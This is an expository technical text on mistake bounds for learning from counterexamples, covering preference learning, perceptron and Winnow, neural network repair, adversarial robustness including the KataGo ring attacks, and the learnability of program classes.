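The unknown preferences are a list of $d$ numbers between $-1$ and 1. There is one for each state except a reference state, because adding the same amount to every state's reward changes no decision. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the lists still possible, and acts as if its centre were the truth. When it surprises the person, the demonstration shows that the true list lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that is left. Each correction shrinks the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. A small region around the true list always survives, so the shrinking has to stop. The number of corrections is at most

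$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is about 1,065 corrections, which is a lot to ask of one person. Amin and colleagues also proved that an adversary choosing the tasks can force on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes by running a binary search on each preference in turn. The upper bound has an extra factor of about $d$, and they did not close the gap. If the person demonstrates single runs instead of the policy's long-run behaviour, the agent has to average over batches of mistakes, and the bound rises to roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

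An agent that can choose its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations, on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ regardless of the number of states. It can design a task in which one demonstration settles a separate yes-or-no question about each state's reward, and so run all the binary searches at once.

When someone else picks the tasks, the agent can stop surprising the person long before it knows their preferences. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could surprise the person again, however the agent breaks ties, then the agent's estimate of every preference is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Checking that condition would require the answers to tasks that nobody has set.

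## Linear models and neural networks: margins, tolerances and the choice of counterexample

A learner needs at most ten corrections to learn a weighted sum of ten features if each correction gives the sum's true value. Many models, however, output only yes or no. Suppose a crane stays upright as long as a weighted sum of load, reach and wind speed is below some limit, and the learner knows neither the weights nor the limit. Each trial shows only whether the crane tipped. If reach and wind speed never change, the learner has to find an unknown cut-off for the load, as in the beam example, and an adversary can force a mistake in every round. Neural networks with real-valued weights can represent the same cut-offs, so a finite mistake bound for them requires a further assumption.

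### The perceptron

The usual assumption is a margin, meaning no input is too close to the boundary between yes and no. Let each input $x$ be a vector of $d$ numbers with Euclidean length at most $R$. One of these numbers can be a constant, which makes the limit another weight. Let the answer $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the true weight vector $w^*$ have length 1. The margin is $\gamma$ if every input satisfies $y\,(w^* \cdot x) \geq \gamma$.

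The perceptron, a learning rule from 1958, works as follows:

1. Start with all weights at zero, $w = 0$.
2. Predict $+1$ if $w \cdot x \geq 0$, and $-1$ otherwise.
3. After a mistake, replace $w$ with $w + yx$.

Kakade, in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, proves the mistake bound by tracking how well $w$ lines up with $w^*$ and how long $w$ gets. Each mistake adds $y\,(w^* \cdot x)$ to $w^* \cdot w$, which is at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ mistakes $w^* \cdot w \geq M\gamma$. Each mistake also changes the squared length of $w$ to

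$$\|w + yx\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y\,(w \cdot x) + \|x\|^2 \leq \|w\|^2 + R^2,$$

because $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is never positive when the prediction was wrong. After $M$ mistakes the length of $w$ is therefore at most $R\sqrt{M}$. Since $w^*$ has length 1, $w^* \cdot w$ can't exceed the length of $w$. So $M\gamma \leq R\sqrt{M}$, which gives

$$M \leq \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the perceptron makes at most 10,000 mistakes, however many features the inputs have. The algorithm doesn't require the margin as an input.

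An adversary can force all 10,000 mistakes. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If every true weight is either $0.01$ or $-0.01$, the weight vector has length 1 and the margin is 0.01. Any pattern of signs is possible, so the adversary can present each of the 10,000 inputs once and call every prediction wrong.

With few features, a different learner does better. Kakade rounds the weights to a grid fine enough that some point on it still classifies every input correctly, then applies halving to the grid. The bound is

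$$d \log_2\left(\frac{4dR}{\gamma} + 1\right)$$

when $4dR/\gamma$ is a whole number. For ten features and the same margin, that is 119 mistakes. The perceptron's guarantee becomes the better one at about 560 features. A literal vote over the grid would involve about $10^{36}$ candidates even for ten features, though Kakade notes that a variant based on the ellipsoid method runs efficiently.

A planner may well violate the margin assumption. If the job is to lift the heaviest load the crane can manage, the search will favor loads near the boundary. A weaker form of the bound still holds if the real run also shows how narrowly the crane stood or fell. The learner can then ignore mistakes within $\gamma$ of the boundary and update only on the others, which the proof still limits to $(R/\gamma)^2$. But the planner can exploit the ignored errors indefinitely, so this is only acceptable if those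 errors are harmless.

### A few relevant features among many

If the features are either on or off, the inputs can't get arbitrarily close to the boundary, and the difficulty is finding the features that matter. Suppose a building has $n = 10{,}000$ sensors, and an alarm sounds whenever at least one of $k = 5$ particular sensors is on. Littlestone designed the Winnow algorithm for this kind of problem. Every sensor starts with a weight of 1, and Winnow predicts an alarm if the sensors that are on have a total weight above $n/2$, here 5,000. If the alarm sounds unexpectedly, Winnow doubles the weight of every sensor that was on. If a predicted alarm doesn't sound, Winnow sets the weight of every sensor that was on to zero.

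An unexpected alarm means that at least one of the five relevant sensors was on, so each doubling step doubles at least one relevant weight. Relevant weights never drop to zero, because Winnow sets weights to zero only when all five relevant sensors were off. No weight can exceed $n$, because Winnow doubles a weight only when the total was at most $n/2$. Each relevant weight can therefore double at most $\log_2 n$ times, so there are at most $k \log_2 n$ doubling steps.

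The false alarms follow from the total weight of all the sensors. It starts at $n$, each doubling step adds at most $n/2$, and each false alarm removes at least $n/2$. There can thus be at most two more false alarms than doubling steps, and the total number of mistakes is at most

$$2k \log_2 n + 2.$$

For five relevant sensors among 10,000, that bound is 134 mistakes. Littlestone also proved that no learner can guarantee fewer than $k \lfloor \log_2 (n/k) \rfloor$, which is 50 here. Halving would make at most 59 mistakes but would have to run about $8 \times 10^{17}$ candidates. Winnow stores only 10,000 weights and doesn't need $k$ as an input.

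The perceptron is a poor choice here. A weight of 1 on each of the five relevant sensors and a cut-off of one half describe the alarm correctly, but with those weights the perceptron's bound is about 210,000 mistakes. Littlestone cites experiments by Hampson and Volper in which a perceptron's mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. By contrast, doubling the number of sensors adds only ten mistakes to Winnow's bound.

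### Which margin a network needs

Each neuron in a network has its own boundary. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, showed that the first-layer boundaries determine whether the number of mistakes is finite. They studied networks whose neurons output only a sign, plus or minus. Each first-layer neuron divides the input space with a flat boundary, and together these boundaries cut the space into regions. The later layers receive only information about which region the input is in, so they can only assign an answer to each region.

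The margin condition is that every input lies at least $\gamma$ from every first-layer boundary. Under this condition there is a finite mistake bound that doesn't depend on the network's depth or width. It depends on how many regions can contain inputs, and Daniely and colleagues measure this with the *totally separable packing number* $\mathrm{TS}(d, \gamma)$. This is the largest number of points in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 such that any two can be separated by a flat boundary that stays at least $\gamma$ from all the points. Up to logarithmic factors, their learner makes at most

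$$\frac{\mathrm{TS}(d,\gamma)}{\gamma^2}$$

mistakes, and an adversary can force at least $\mathrm{TS}(d,\gamma)$.

This number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, each of which is either $0.05$ or $-0.05$. One first-layer neuron per input can check its sign. The boundaries of these neurons create $2^{100}$ regions with one point in each, and every point is exactly 0.05 from every boundary. The second layer can have one neuron for each region that should get a "yes", and the output neuron outputs "yes" if any of them is active. Since every pattern of answers fits some such network, the adversary can force $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) mistakes. A single neuron with the same margin needs at most 400 corrections.

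This lower bound is less worrying in practice because it allows networks of any width. A network that can reproduce an arbitrary pattern on $2^{100}$ points needs about $2^{100}$ bits of weights, so nobody could build one. The bound still shows that a first-layer margin alone can't give a useful guarantee when there are many inputs.

Daniely and colleagues found two further conditions that remove the dependence on the number of inputs. One is that the output depends on only $k$ unknown directions in the input space, in which case $k$ replaces $d$ in the bound. With $k = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound is on the order of 360,000 mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, even if the network has a million inputs.

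The other condition is a margin at every neuron in every layer. Each output is then a weighted vote of the neurons below it, and the vote is never close to a tie. So if the learner could draw about $1/\gamma^4$ of those neurons at random, in proportion to their weight in the vote, the sample would very likely give the right answer on every input. Repeating the argument for each of the $L$ hidden layers gives a mistake bound on the order of $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$ when there are two possible answers. With $\gamma = 0.1$, that is about a million mistakes for one hidden layer and ten billion for two. It is an open question whether the number of mistakes has to grow exponentially with depth.

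These results don't yield a practical method. The learner takes a weighted vote among more than $(1/\gamma)^{1/\gamma}$ experts, which is over $10^{26}$ for a margin $\gamma$ of 0.05. It also needs the margin as an input, and the version that works without it may make as many mistakes as the fourth power of the original bound.

### Counting the bits

A network on a computer has a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, so the hypothesis class is finite. With 7 billion 16-bit weights, there are at most $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different networks. The halving bound is therefore 112 billion mistakes, with no assumption about margins.

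That bound is uniform but too large to be useful, since the loop could take 3,500 years at one correction per second. The bound for plain refitting is far larger.

### Repairing a model to meet a specification

Sometimes the learner doesn't have to match a target exactly. An engineer may only require that a network's output stay within certain limits for every input in some set, and many different networks may satisfy that. A counterexample is then an input on which the network breaks the specification, and it comes with a condition to satisfy rather than a single correct answer. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether this version of the loop must end:

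1. Choose the weights with the lowest cost among those that meet the specification on every counterexample so far. The cost may be the training error, for example, or the distance from the original weights.
2. Run a verifier, a program that finds a violation whenever one exists.
3. Stop if there is none. Otherwise, add the violation to the list and repeat.

Whether the loop ends can depend on which violation the verifier returns. In the paper's simplest example, the model has one parameter $\theta$ and computes $\theta - x$, which must be at least 0 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The learner starts at $\theta = 0$ and, after each violation, chooses the smallest $|\theta|$ that fixes all the violations found so far. The smallest $\theta$ that works for every $x$ is 1. If the verifier returns $x = 1/6$, the learner moves to $\theta = 1/6$. The verifier may then return $1/4$, $3/10$, $1/3$ and so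 on, always staying below $1/2$, so $\theta$ never reaches $1/2$ and the loop never ends. A verifier that returns the worst violation starts with $x = 1$, and the first repair is final.

The run is endless partly because the learner always makes the smallest possible repair. If it raised $\theta$ by an extra 0.01 each time, every counterexample would move $\theta$ up by more than 0.01, so there could be at most 100 counterexamples. The final cost would exceed the minimum by at most 0.01. A small tolerance in the *cost* therefore ends the loop here even when the verifier returns unhelpful counterexamples. For a learner that works with a planner, this seems better than relying on getting the worst violation, because a planner returns the plan with the best predicted outcome, which need not contain the model's largest error.

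For linear models, the corrections must end if each counterexample is the worst violation and the allowed inputs form a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. A linear function takes its lowest value over such a shape at a corner, so the worst violation is at a corner. Once the learner has repaired the model there, that corner can't produce another violation. The number of counterexamples is therefore at most the number of corners. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but one with 100 inputs has $2^{100}$, so this bound can also be finite but too large to be useful. Boetius and colleagues extended the argument to single neurons of common types.

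If the inputs are unbounded, even the worst violations may not end the loop. One of their examples is a small network for which, when $\theta_1 \leq 0$ and $\theta_2 > 0$, the specification reduces to

$$\max(0,\ \theta_1 x + \theta_2) \geq 1 \quad \text{for every real } x.$$

The learner can keep a slope of $\theta_1 = -1$ and raise $\theta_2$ just enough to satisfy the counterexamples so far. This moves the line to the right, but it still falls below 1 further along, where the verifier finds the next violation. A flat line with $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 1$ would meet the specification with the same objective value, but nothing forces the learner to choose it.

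Most practical specifications have bounded inputs, and Boetius and colleagues left open whether correcting a neural network must end in that case. The worst violation can lie anywhere inside the allowed set and can move whenever the weights change, so counting corners doesn't help prove that the process ends. But bounded inputs also make it hard to construct an endless run, because the counterexamples can't grow without bound.

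### Does the choice matter in practice?

Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that returns the worst violation with one that stops at the first it finds. They used 50 repair problems for a network that recognises handwritten digits (MNIST), 34 for aircraft control networks (ACAS Xu), 100 for a network that predicts particle collisions, and 50 for networks that look up database entries.

On the digit and aircraft networks, using the worst violations more often led to a repair in fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that the verifier that stopped early was usually faster overall. On the smaller networks, the two verifiers' total times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. Some repairs failed, but the experiments showed no practical disadvantage from using arbitrary violations. The endless run in the one-parameter example requires an unlucky sequence of counterexamples, and nothing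 steers an ordinary verifier toward one.

A quick search that can miss violations was even more useful. On the digit network, it was about ten times faster than the verifier that stopped early, and it sometimes found larger violations. Boetius and colleagues ran the verifier only when the quick search found nothing more. A planner could replace the quick search, with a verifier run at the end.

The result about corners also led to a better repair method for linear models. The database models in the second stage of the lookup have a single input, so the allowed set has only two corners. The learner can impose the condition at both corners from the start and solve for the best weights without a loop. At the stricter of two error limits, this method met the specification for 72% of the models, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods that add counterexamples one at a time.

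### A repair loop that must end

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the same loop to policies that act over many steps, again without a general guarantee that it ends. In November 2026, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues proved termination in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* for a restricted kind of controller, one that divides the possible states into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each.

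The ReachECO procedure computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. If this set includes an unsafe state, the procedure looks for different actions that avoid it. If no action helps at one step, it goes back a step and tries again, because the mistake may have come much earlier. A car close to an obstacle, for example, may already be going too fast to brake in time. Because there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps, the procedure must end, either with a controller that it has proved safe over the chosen period or with the answer "unknown".

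The procedure repaired all five cruise controllers that Kresse and colleagues tested. When they gave it only the definition of a collision and full braking as the alternative action, it took about 19 seconds per controller. Comparable neural networks all still had some unsafe runs after 200,000 steps of fine-tuning with another method. In another task, a controller for a simulated car had no unsafe runs in 1,000 trials, but ReachECO found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO made the controller provably safe by changing 39 cells. The violation may have been a rare failure that the trials missed, or the calculation may have been too cautious.

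The proof depends on there being finitely many cells, so it doesn't settle the question for ordinary networks with bounded inputs. Kresse and colleagues also tested only systems with few dimensions, and they describe scaling up as the most important remaining challenge.

### Counting successful attacks

The mistake bound also limits the number of successful deliberate attacks on a model. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied an attacker that alters an ordinary example, such as a photograph, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker knows the current classifier, but the learner doesn't know which alterations the attacker can make. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered example and its correct label and can update the classifier.

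Every successful attack is a mistake on a labelled input. If some classifier in the class withstands every possible alteration, the number of successful attacks is at most the learner's mistake bound. For the best learner, this number is at most the Littlestone dimension. These bounds hold whether the attacker is weak or strong, even if it changes its method at any time.

Ordinary examples can't always replace this experience. Montasser and colleagues proved that, with a million possible cut-offs, some attacker succeeds about ten times against any learner, even one that knows exactly how often each ordinary example occurs. The upper bound is 19 successful attacks. For other classes, the gap between the bounds may be much larger. If the Littlestone dimension is a million, their general lower bound guarantees only about two successful attacks. They left open which bound is closer to the truth.

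They also considered a developer who has to finish training before releasing the model. The developer runs an attack program against each version, corrects the model after every successful attack, and releases a version that has withstood enough attempts in a row. For a class of Littlestone dimension $L$, on the order of $L \log(L/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples and attempts are enough to bring the attacker's success rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. But this guarantee covers only the attack program used in training, and a different one may find errors that the first missed.

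### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of contest with KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games, although the attacker lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until too late. The attacker plans by searching through possible continuations, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

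Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against this attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker when using a moderate amount of search, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as the final KataGo, beat it in 90% of games. Even with a much deeper search of 65,536 steps per move, KataGo lost 42% of games.

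They then trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. With less than 5% of the defender's computing power, it won 81% of games against the final version at 512 search steps per move. More search did help against this attacker, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps.

All these attackers used rings of stones. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a human finds them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned the particular shapes it lost to rather than the general rule that a ring can be captured. A ring attack also beat a program that Tseng and colleagues trained with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, winning 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

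Hand-made training positions failed in a similar way. KataGo's developer had added positions based on the original attack, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. After further training, though, that attacker won 92% of games. Another attacker won 91% with a trick that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture.

These results don't contradict the mistake bounds. Nine rounds is far below any bound based on the size of a neural network, and each round included many lost games. KataGo also wasn't a consistent learner, since it usually still lost some games to the attacker it had just trained against. The experiment therefore can't show whether the loop would ever end, but it does show that correcting thousands of examples of one error can leave close variants for the next attacker to find.

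Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Because defending against a fixed attack takes comparatively little computation, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, though the known bounds give no useful estimate of how many attacks that would take. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it, which is the situation that Montasser and colleagues' attack bound describes.

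## Programs as hypotheses: finitely many counterexamples without a common bound

A network with 7 billion weights has a mistake bound of 112 billion because the halving bound counts every possible setting of the weights. If a short program describes the true behaviour, the learner may need far fewer corrections. But programs can be any length, so no single bound covers all programs.

### A limit that can be any whole number

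The shelf that holds every load below $t$ kilograms, where $t$ can be any whole number, is the simplest case. A learner that raises its guess by as little as possible after each mistake may make $t-1$ mistakes. A doubling search usually makes far fewer:

1. Start with $h = 0$. Predict that loads up to $2h$ will hold and that heavier ones will collapse the shelf.
2. If a load heavier than $2h$ holds, make that load the new $h$.
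3. If a load of $2h$ or less collapses the shelf, the limit is one of at most $h$ numbers, from $h+1$ to $2h$. Find it by binary search.

The first mistake in step 2 raises $h$ to at least 1, the second to at least 3 and the third to at least 7. After $j$ such mistakes $h$ is at least $2^j - 1$. Since $h$ stays below $t$, there are at most $\log_2 t$ of them. Step 3 adds one mistake, and the binary search adds at most $\log_2 t$ more, so the total is at most

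$$2\lfloor \log_2 t \rfloor + 1.$$

For a limit of a billion, the bound is 59 mistakes instead of 999,999,999. For a limit of 5, the bound is 5 mistakes, one more than the slower learner's 4.

The logarithm is unavoidable, since the adversary's binary search can force $n$ mistakes on the limits from 1 to $2^n$.

### Trying programs in order, or letting them vote

Now let the hypothesis class be all programs in a language where every program halts, such as one in which each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. For every $t$, some program checks whether a load is below $t$, so this class has no uniform bound either.

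One learner lists the programs from shortest to longest and submits the first that fits every answer so far. Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, uses this learner to show that any class whose members can be numbered has a finite mistake bound for each target. Every mistake eliminates a program that comes before the true one, so if the true program is number $k$, the learner makes at most $k-1$ mistakes. It can make all $k-1$ if each counterexample refutes only the program submitted, as can happen with the simulators of the room with one unlocked door. A 300-bit program can have more than $10^{89}$ programs ahead of it.

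A weighted vote gives a much better bound. It requires a language in which no program is the beginning of another. A program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the learner predicts the answer with the most total weight among the surviving programs. Once it sees the correct answer, it drops the programs that got it wrong. Lu traces the idea of favouring short descriptions to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s.

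The weights add up to at most 1. If we produce an endless string of bits by tossing a fair coin, the chance that the string begins with a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The string can't begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other, so these chances add up to at most 1.

When the learner makes a mistake, the right answer had no more weight behind it than the answer the learner chose, so at most half of the surviving weight remains. After $M$ mistakes, at most $2^{-M}$ is left. The true program is never dropped, and if it has $L$ bits, its weight is $2^{-L}$. So $2^{-L} \leq 2^{-M}$, which gives

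$$M \leq L.$$

If the true program has 300 bits, the learner makes at most 300 mistakes, even though it starts with infinitely many candidates. If several programs behave the same way, the shortest determines the bound.

Ordinary program files don't meet the condition that no program is the beginning of another, but they do if each file starts with its length. For a 300-bit program, the length has nine binary digits. Writing each digit twice and then 01 to mark the end takes 20 bits, so the bound becomes 320. The same method works for the shelf if the learner votes over the possible limits alone. A limit of a billion takes 30 binary digits plus 12 bits for the length, so the learner makes at most 42 mistakes by voting, compared with 59 for the doubling search.

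The vote reduces the number of mistakes but not the amount of computation. A computer can't add up infinitely many weights, but it can estimate the vote. Suppose the weights of all programs add up to exactly 1, and the learner keeps running programs until the total weight of those it hasn't run is at most half that of the survivors it has run. The answer it picks then has at least a third of the surviving weight. By the same argument as for estimated votes over a finite list, the mistake bound for a 300-bit program rises from 300 to 512. But the surviving weight may be as small as $2^{-300}$, so the learner may have to run more than $10^{89}$ programs before it can stop. Trying programs in order can take about as long, so practical systems need another way to find candidates, such as having a language model write them.

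### Programs that may never halt

In a general-purpose language such as Python, some programs run forever, and no general method can determine whether a running program will finish. Both learners can therefore get stuck waiting for a candidate program's output.

The programs that always halt can be numbered, so a learner that somehow had the list would have a finite mistake bound for each target. But no computer program can play the learner's role. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, use what they call an "evil sequence" to defeat any learner that is a program and always answers. The target is another program. On input $n$, it computes its own answers to the earlier inputs, gives them to a copy of the learner, and outputs the opposite of the learner's prediction for $n$. This target always halts because the learner does. If the inputs arrive in order,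 the learner is wrong every time, even though the target was fixed from the start.

A restricted language avoids this problem because it can't express the target that defeats its own learner, so it must leave out some programs that always halt. Lu's 2026 paper shows that, for yes-or-no answers on whole-number inputs, an always-halting learner exists if and only if every target appears on a numbered list of functions for which a single always-halting program takes two numbers, $i$ and $x$, and returns function $i$'s answer to input $x$. If the functions and rounds are numbered from 0, the learner makes at most $2k$ mistakes on function $k$. In round $n$ it considers only functions 0 to $n$, so it may make $k$ mistakes before it considers function $k$. After that, each mistake eliminates one of the $k$ functions earlier on the list.

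That learner also gives an answer when the data fit no function on the list. Requiring this rules out some classes that could otherwise be learned. Kalociński and Steifer built such a class from the evil sequences, in which the target that defeats program $n$ begins with $n$ zeros and a one. A learner can predict 0 until it sees a one. If that one is at position $m$, at most $m+1$ targets remain, and the learner runs them side by side until one reproduces the data. Some of these runs may never finish, but the true target's run will. So a program can learn this class as long as the answers fit some member, but it may run forever if they don't, and no program that always halts can learn the class.

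A simple remedy is to set a time limit and treat any program that runs for more than a million steps as answering "no". Every program then halts, and the bound of 300 mistakes holds again. The target must then finish within the limit, but a slower simulator would be of little use to a planner.

### When each target has its own bound

Numbering the hypotheses is enough for a target-dependent bound, but it isn't necessary. Suppose a floor is a continuous line with finitely many slippery points. There are too many such floors to number, but a learner that predicts "normal" everywhere except at the slippery points it has already found makes only one mistake per slippery point.

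Both cases meet Lu's exact condition for a target-dependent bound, which is that the class is the union of a numbered list of subclasses $H_1, H_2, \dots$ with finite Littlestone dimensions $d_1, d_2, \dots$. The floors with at most $n$ slippery points form a subclass of dimension $n$, and each single program forms a subclass of dimension 0.

Lu's learner doesn't know which subclass contains the target, so it runs one predictor for each:

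1. For each $n$, run the Standard Optimal Algorithm on $H_n$, and let $e_n$ be the number of mistakes it has made so far.
2. Predict with the algorithm that has the lowest score $e_n + n$.
3. After the answer, update the mistake count of every algorithm, including those the learner did not follow.

There are infinitely many scores, but a score is never lower than $n$. The learner therefore needs to compare only the algorithms with $n \leq e_1 + 1$.

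For the bound, suppose the target is in $H_k$, which has dimension $d$. Algorithm $k$ makes at most $d$ mistakes, so its score never exceeds $d+k$, and neither does the lowest score. The learner therefore follows only algorithms numbered up to $d+k$, and each of them causes at most $d+k$ mistakes before its score is too high. The total is at most

$$(d+k)^2.$$

With $d = 10$ and $k = 5$, this bound is 225 mistakes. A closer count lowers it to 120, because algorithm $n$ starts with a score of $n$, so it can cause at most $16-n$ mistakes.

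A weighted vote lowers the number further. Algorithm $n$ starts with weight $1/(n(n+1))$, so that the weights add up to 1, and its weight is halved whenever it errs. Each time the vote errs, the total weight falls by at least a quarter, while algorithm 5 keeps at least $2^{-10}/30$, so the vote makes at most 35 mistakes.

Conversely, suppose some learner has a finite limit for each target. Grouping the targets by their limits gives the list, and the subclass with limit $n$ has dimension at most $n$.

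Lu points out that dividing the class into smaller subclasses lowers their dimensions but increases their number. If each program is its own subclass, the bound for a 300-bit program can exceed $10^{178}$. If all programs of the same length form one subclass, the subclass of 300-bit programs has at most $2^{300}$ members, so its dimension is at most 300 and the bound is $600^2$, or 360,000. The vote weighted by program length gives a bound of only 300.

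Random inputs don't make more classes learnable. Lu proved that the same condition is necessary if the inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution and the target's bound must hold with certainty. If some sequence of inputs breaks the bound, a distribution that gives each of those inputs a positive probability will sometimes produce that sequence.

### An adversary that never commits

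In all these results, the adversary fixes the target at the start. If it can delay that choice, the relevant result is instead the dichotomy that Kalociński and Steifer, like Lu, credit to Bousquet and colleagues.

Some learner makes only finitely many mistakes on every run unless the class has an infinite mistake tree. This is a complete tree of questions with infinite depth, where every finite path from the root has answers that fit some hypothesis. If the class has such a tree, the adversary can force a mistake in every round.

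That learner comes from a game in which every prediction is declared wrong. The adversary names inputs, the learner predicts, and the learner wins once no hypothesis fits the answers so far. Because the learner can only win after finitely many moves, one of the two players must have a winning strategy. A winning strategy for the adversary is an infinite mistake tree. If there is no such tree, the learner has a winning strategy and can use it in the real game, advancing a step only after an actual mistake. If it made infinitely many mistakes, no hypothesis would fit the answers, which the rules forbid.

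Whole-number limits have mistake trees of every finite depth but no infinite one, because once a load of $x$ kilograms has collapsed the shelf, only $x$ limits remain. The doubling search can still make mistakes forever, because the adversary can keep answering "holds" to heavier and heavier loads without settling on a limit. A learner that predicts "holds" until the shelf collapses, and then runs a binary search, makes finitely many mistakes on every run. However, its number of mistakes has no bound that depends only on the target. Even if the limit is 5, the first collapse may come at a billion kilograms, and the binary search then starts from there.

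Programs do have an infinite tree. The adversary asks about inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and any finite pattern of answers fits a program that contains the pattern as a table. A target-dependent bound therefore doesn't guarantee an end to the mistakes if the target isn't fixed. The faulty point on a line shows that the reverse is also false:

| Class | Target fixed at the start | Adversary never commits |
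|---|---|---|
| Whole-number cut-offs | A bound for each target | Finitely many mistakes on every run |
| Programs that always halt | A bound for each target | Possibly a mistake every round |
| A faulty point on a line, tested in finite batches | Finitely many on every run, but no bound for each target | Finitely many mistakes on every run |
| Real-valued cut-offs | Possibly a mistake every round | Possibly a mistake every round |

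The column for fixed targets applies to a planner, which can choose what to try but can't change how the world works as it goes along.

For fixed targets, Lu's 2026 paper describes exactly which classes allow finitely many mistakes on every run. The learner ranks all finite sets of possible observations and bases its predictions on the earliest-ranked subset of what it has seen so far. On the slippery floor, for example, that subset is the slippery points found so far. The ranking must ensure that contradictory sets of observations never lead to the same subset and that no target allows the rank to move earlier forever. Each mistake moves the learner to a subset with an earlier rank, so the mistakes must stop. Lu proved that such a ranking exists for every class that can be learned with finitely many mistakes on every run. OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to the proof, and a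 version written for the proof checker Lean covers the main theorem.

If a program's inputs can be numbered, as digital files can, then a learner can be guaranteed to make finitely many mistakes on every run only if the hypotheses can be numbered too. Trying the hypotheses in order then bounds the number of mistakes for each target. A class like the faulty point, with finitely many mistakes on every run but no bound for each target, is therefore possible only when the inputs can't be numbered, as with batches of real numbers.

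### Why no procedure can classify every class

*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) shows how a description of a class can encode the answer to an unsolvable problem. For any computer program $M$, let the class contain every function that outputs "yes" on only finitely many whole numbers, and only on numbers $n$ for which $M$ is still running after $n$ steps.

If $M$ halts after $K$ steps, only the first $K$ inputs can have the answer "yes", and the Littlestone dimension is $K$. If $M$ never halts, the restriction has no effect, and the class has an infinite mistake tree. A procedure that distinguished these cases for every class would determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

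Caro also built a class whose dimension is 0 if a given system of mathematical axioms is consistent and infinite if it is not. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove that this dimension is 0.

In either of Caro's constructions, a learner that predicts "no" except on inputs already known to be "yes" makes at most as many mistakes on each target as there are inputs on which that target outputs "yes". There is no general way to determine whether one bound works for all targets.

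### Does it matter which counterexample comes back?

Software engineers use the correction loop to write programs in a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, with a verifier in place of the planner. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) asked whether more informative counterexamples would let the loop find programs it otherwise couldn't. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), they extended the analysis by comparing learners with limited and unlimited memory.

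In this setting, the target is a set of permitted behaviours, each represented by a whole number. The learner sees a stream of examples that eventually includes every permitted behaviour. A counterexample is a behaviour that the learner's proposed program allows but the target does not include. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program, however many corrections that takes.

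The same classes can be learned whether the verifier returns the smallest counterexample or an arbitrary one. Given a counterexample $c$, the learner can find the smallest by testing, in increasing order, each smaller behaviour that its program allowed. For each one, it submits a program that allows only that behaviour. The first behaviour whose program the verifier rejects is the smallest counterexample, and if the verifier rejects none, the smallest is $c$. This may take up to $c$ extra queries, and it assumes that the learner may submit such programs.

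The result is different for history-bounded counterexamples, which must be smaller than the largest permitted behaviour seen so far. Jha and Seshia compare this to looking for bugs by slightly altering correct runs. With unlimited memory, a learner can do strictly less with these counterexamples than with arbitrary ones. Their example is the class of sets $\{0, 1, \dots, i\}$, but it doesn't show this as stated, since a learner can identify such a set from the stream alone by always proposing the numbers up to the largest one seen. Adding the set of all whole numbers to the class fixes the example.

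In that larger class, every forbidden number is larger than every permitted one, so the verifier never returns anything. Suppose the learner can identify every finite set. We show it 0 until it proposes $\{0\}$, then 1 until it proposes $\{0, 1\}$, and so on. The complete stream contains every whole number, but the learner never settles on the set of all whole numbers. The problem is easy with arbitrary counterexamples, because the learner can first propose the set of all whole numbers, and any counterexample shows that the target is finite. A planner that only tries small changes to plans that have already worked could similarly fail to find the counterexamples needed to correct a model.

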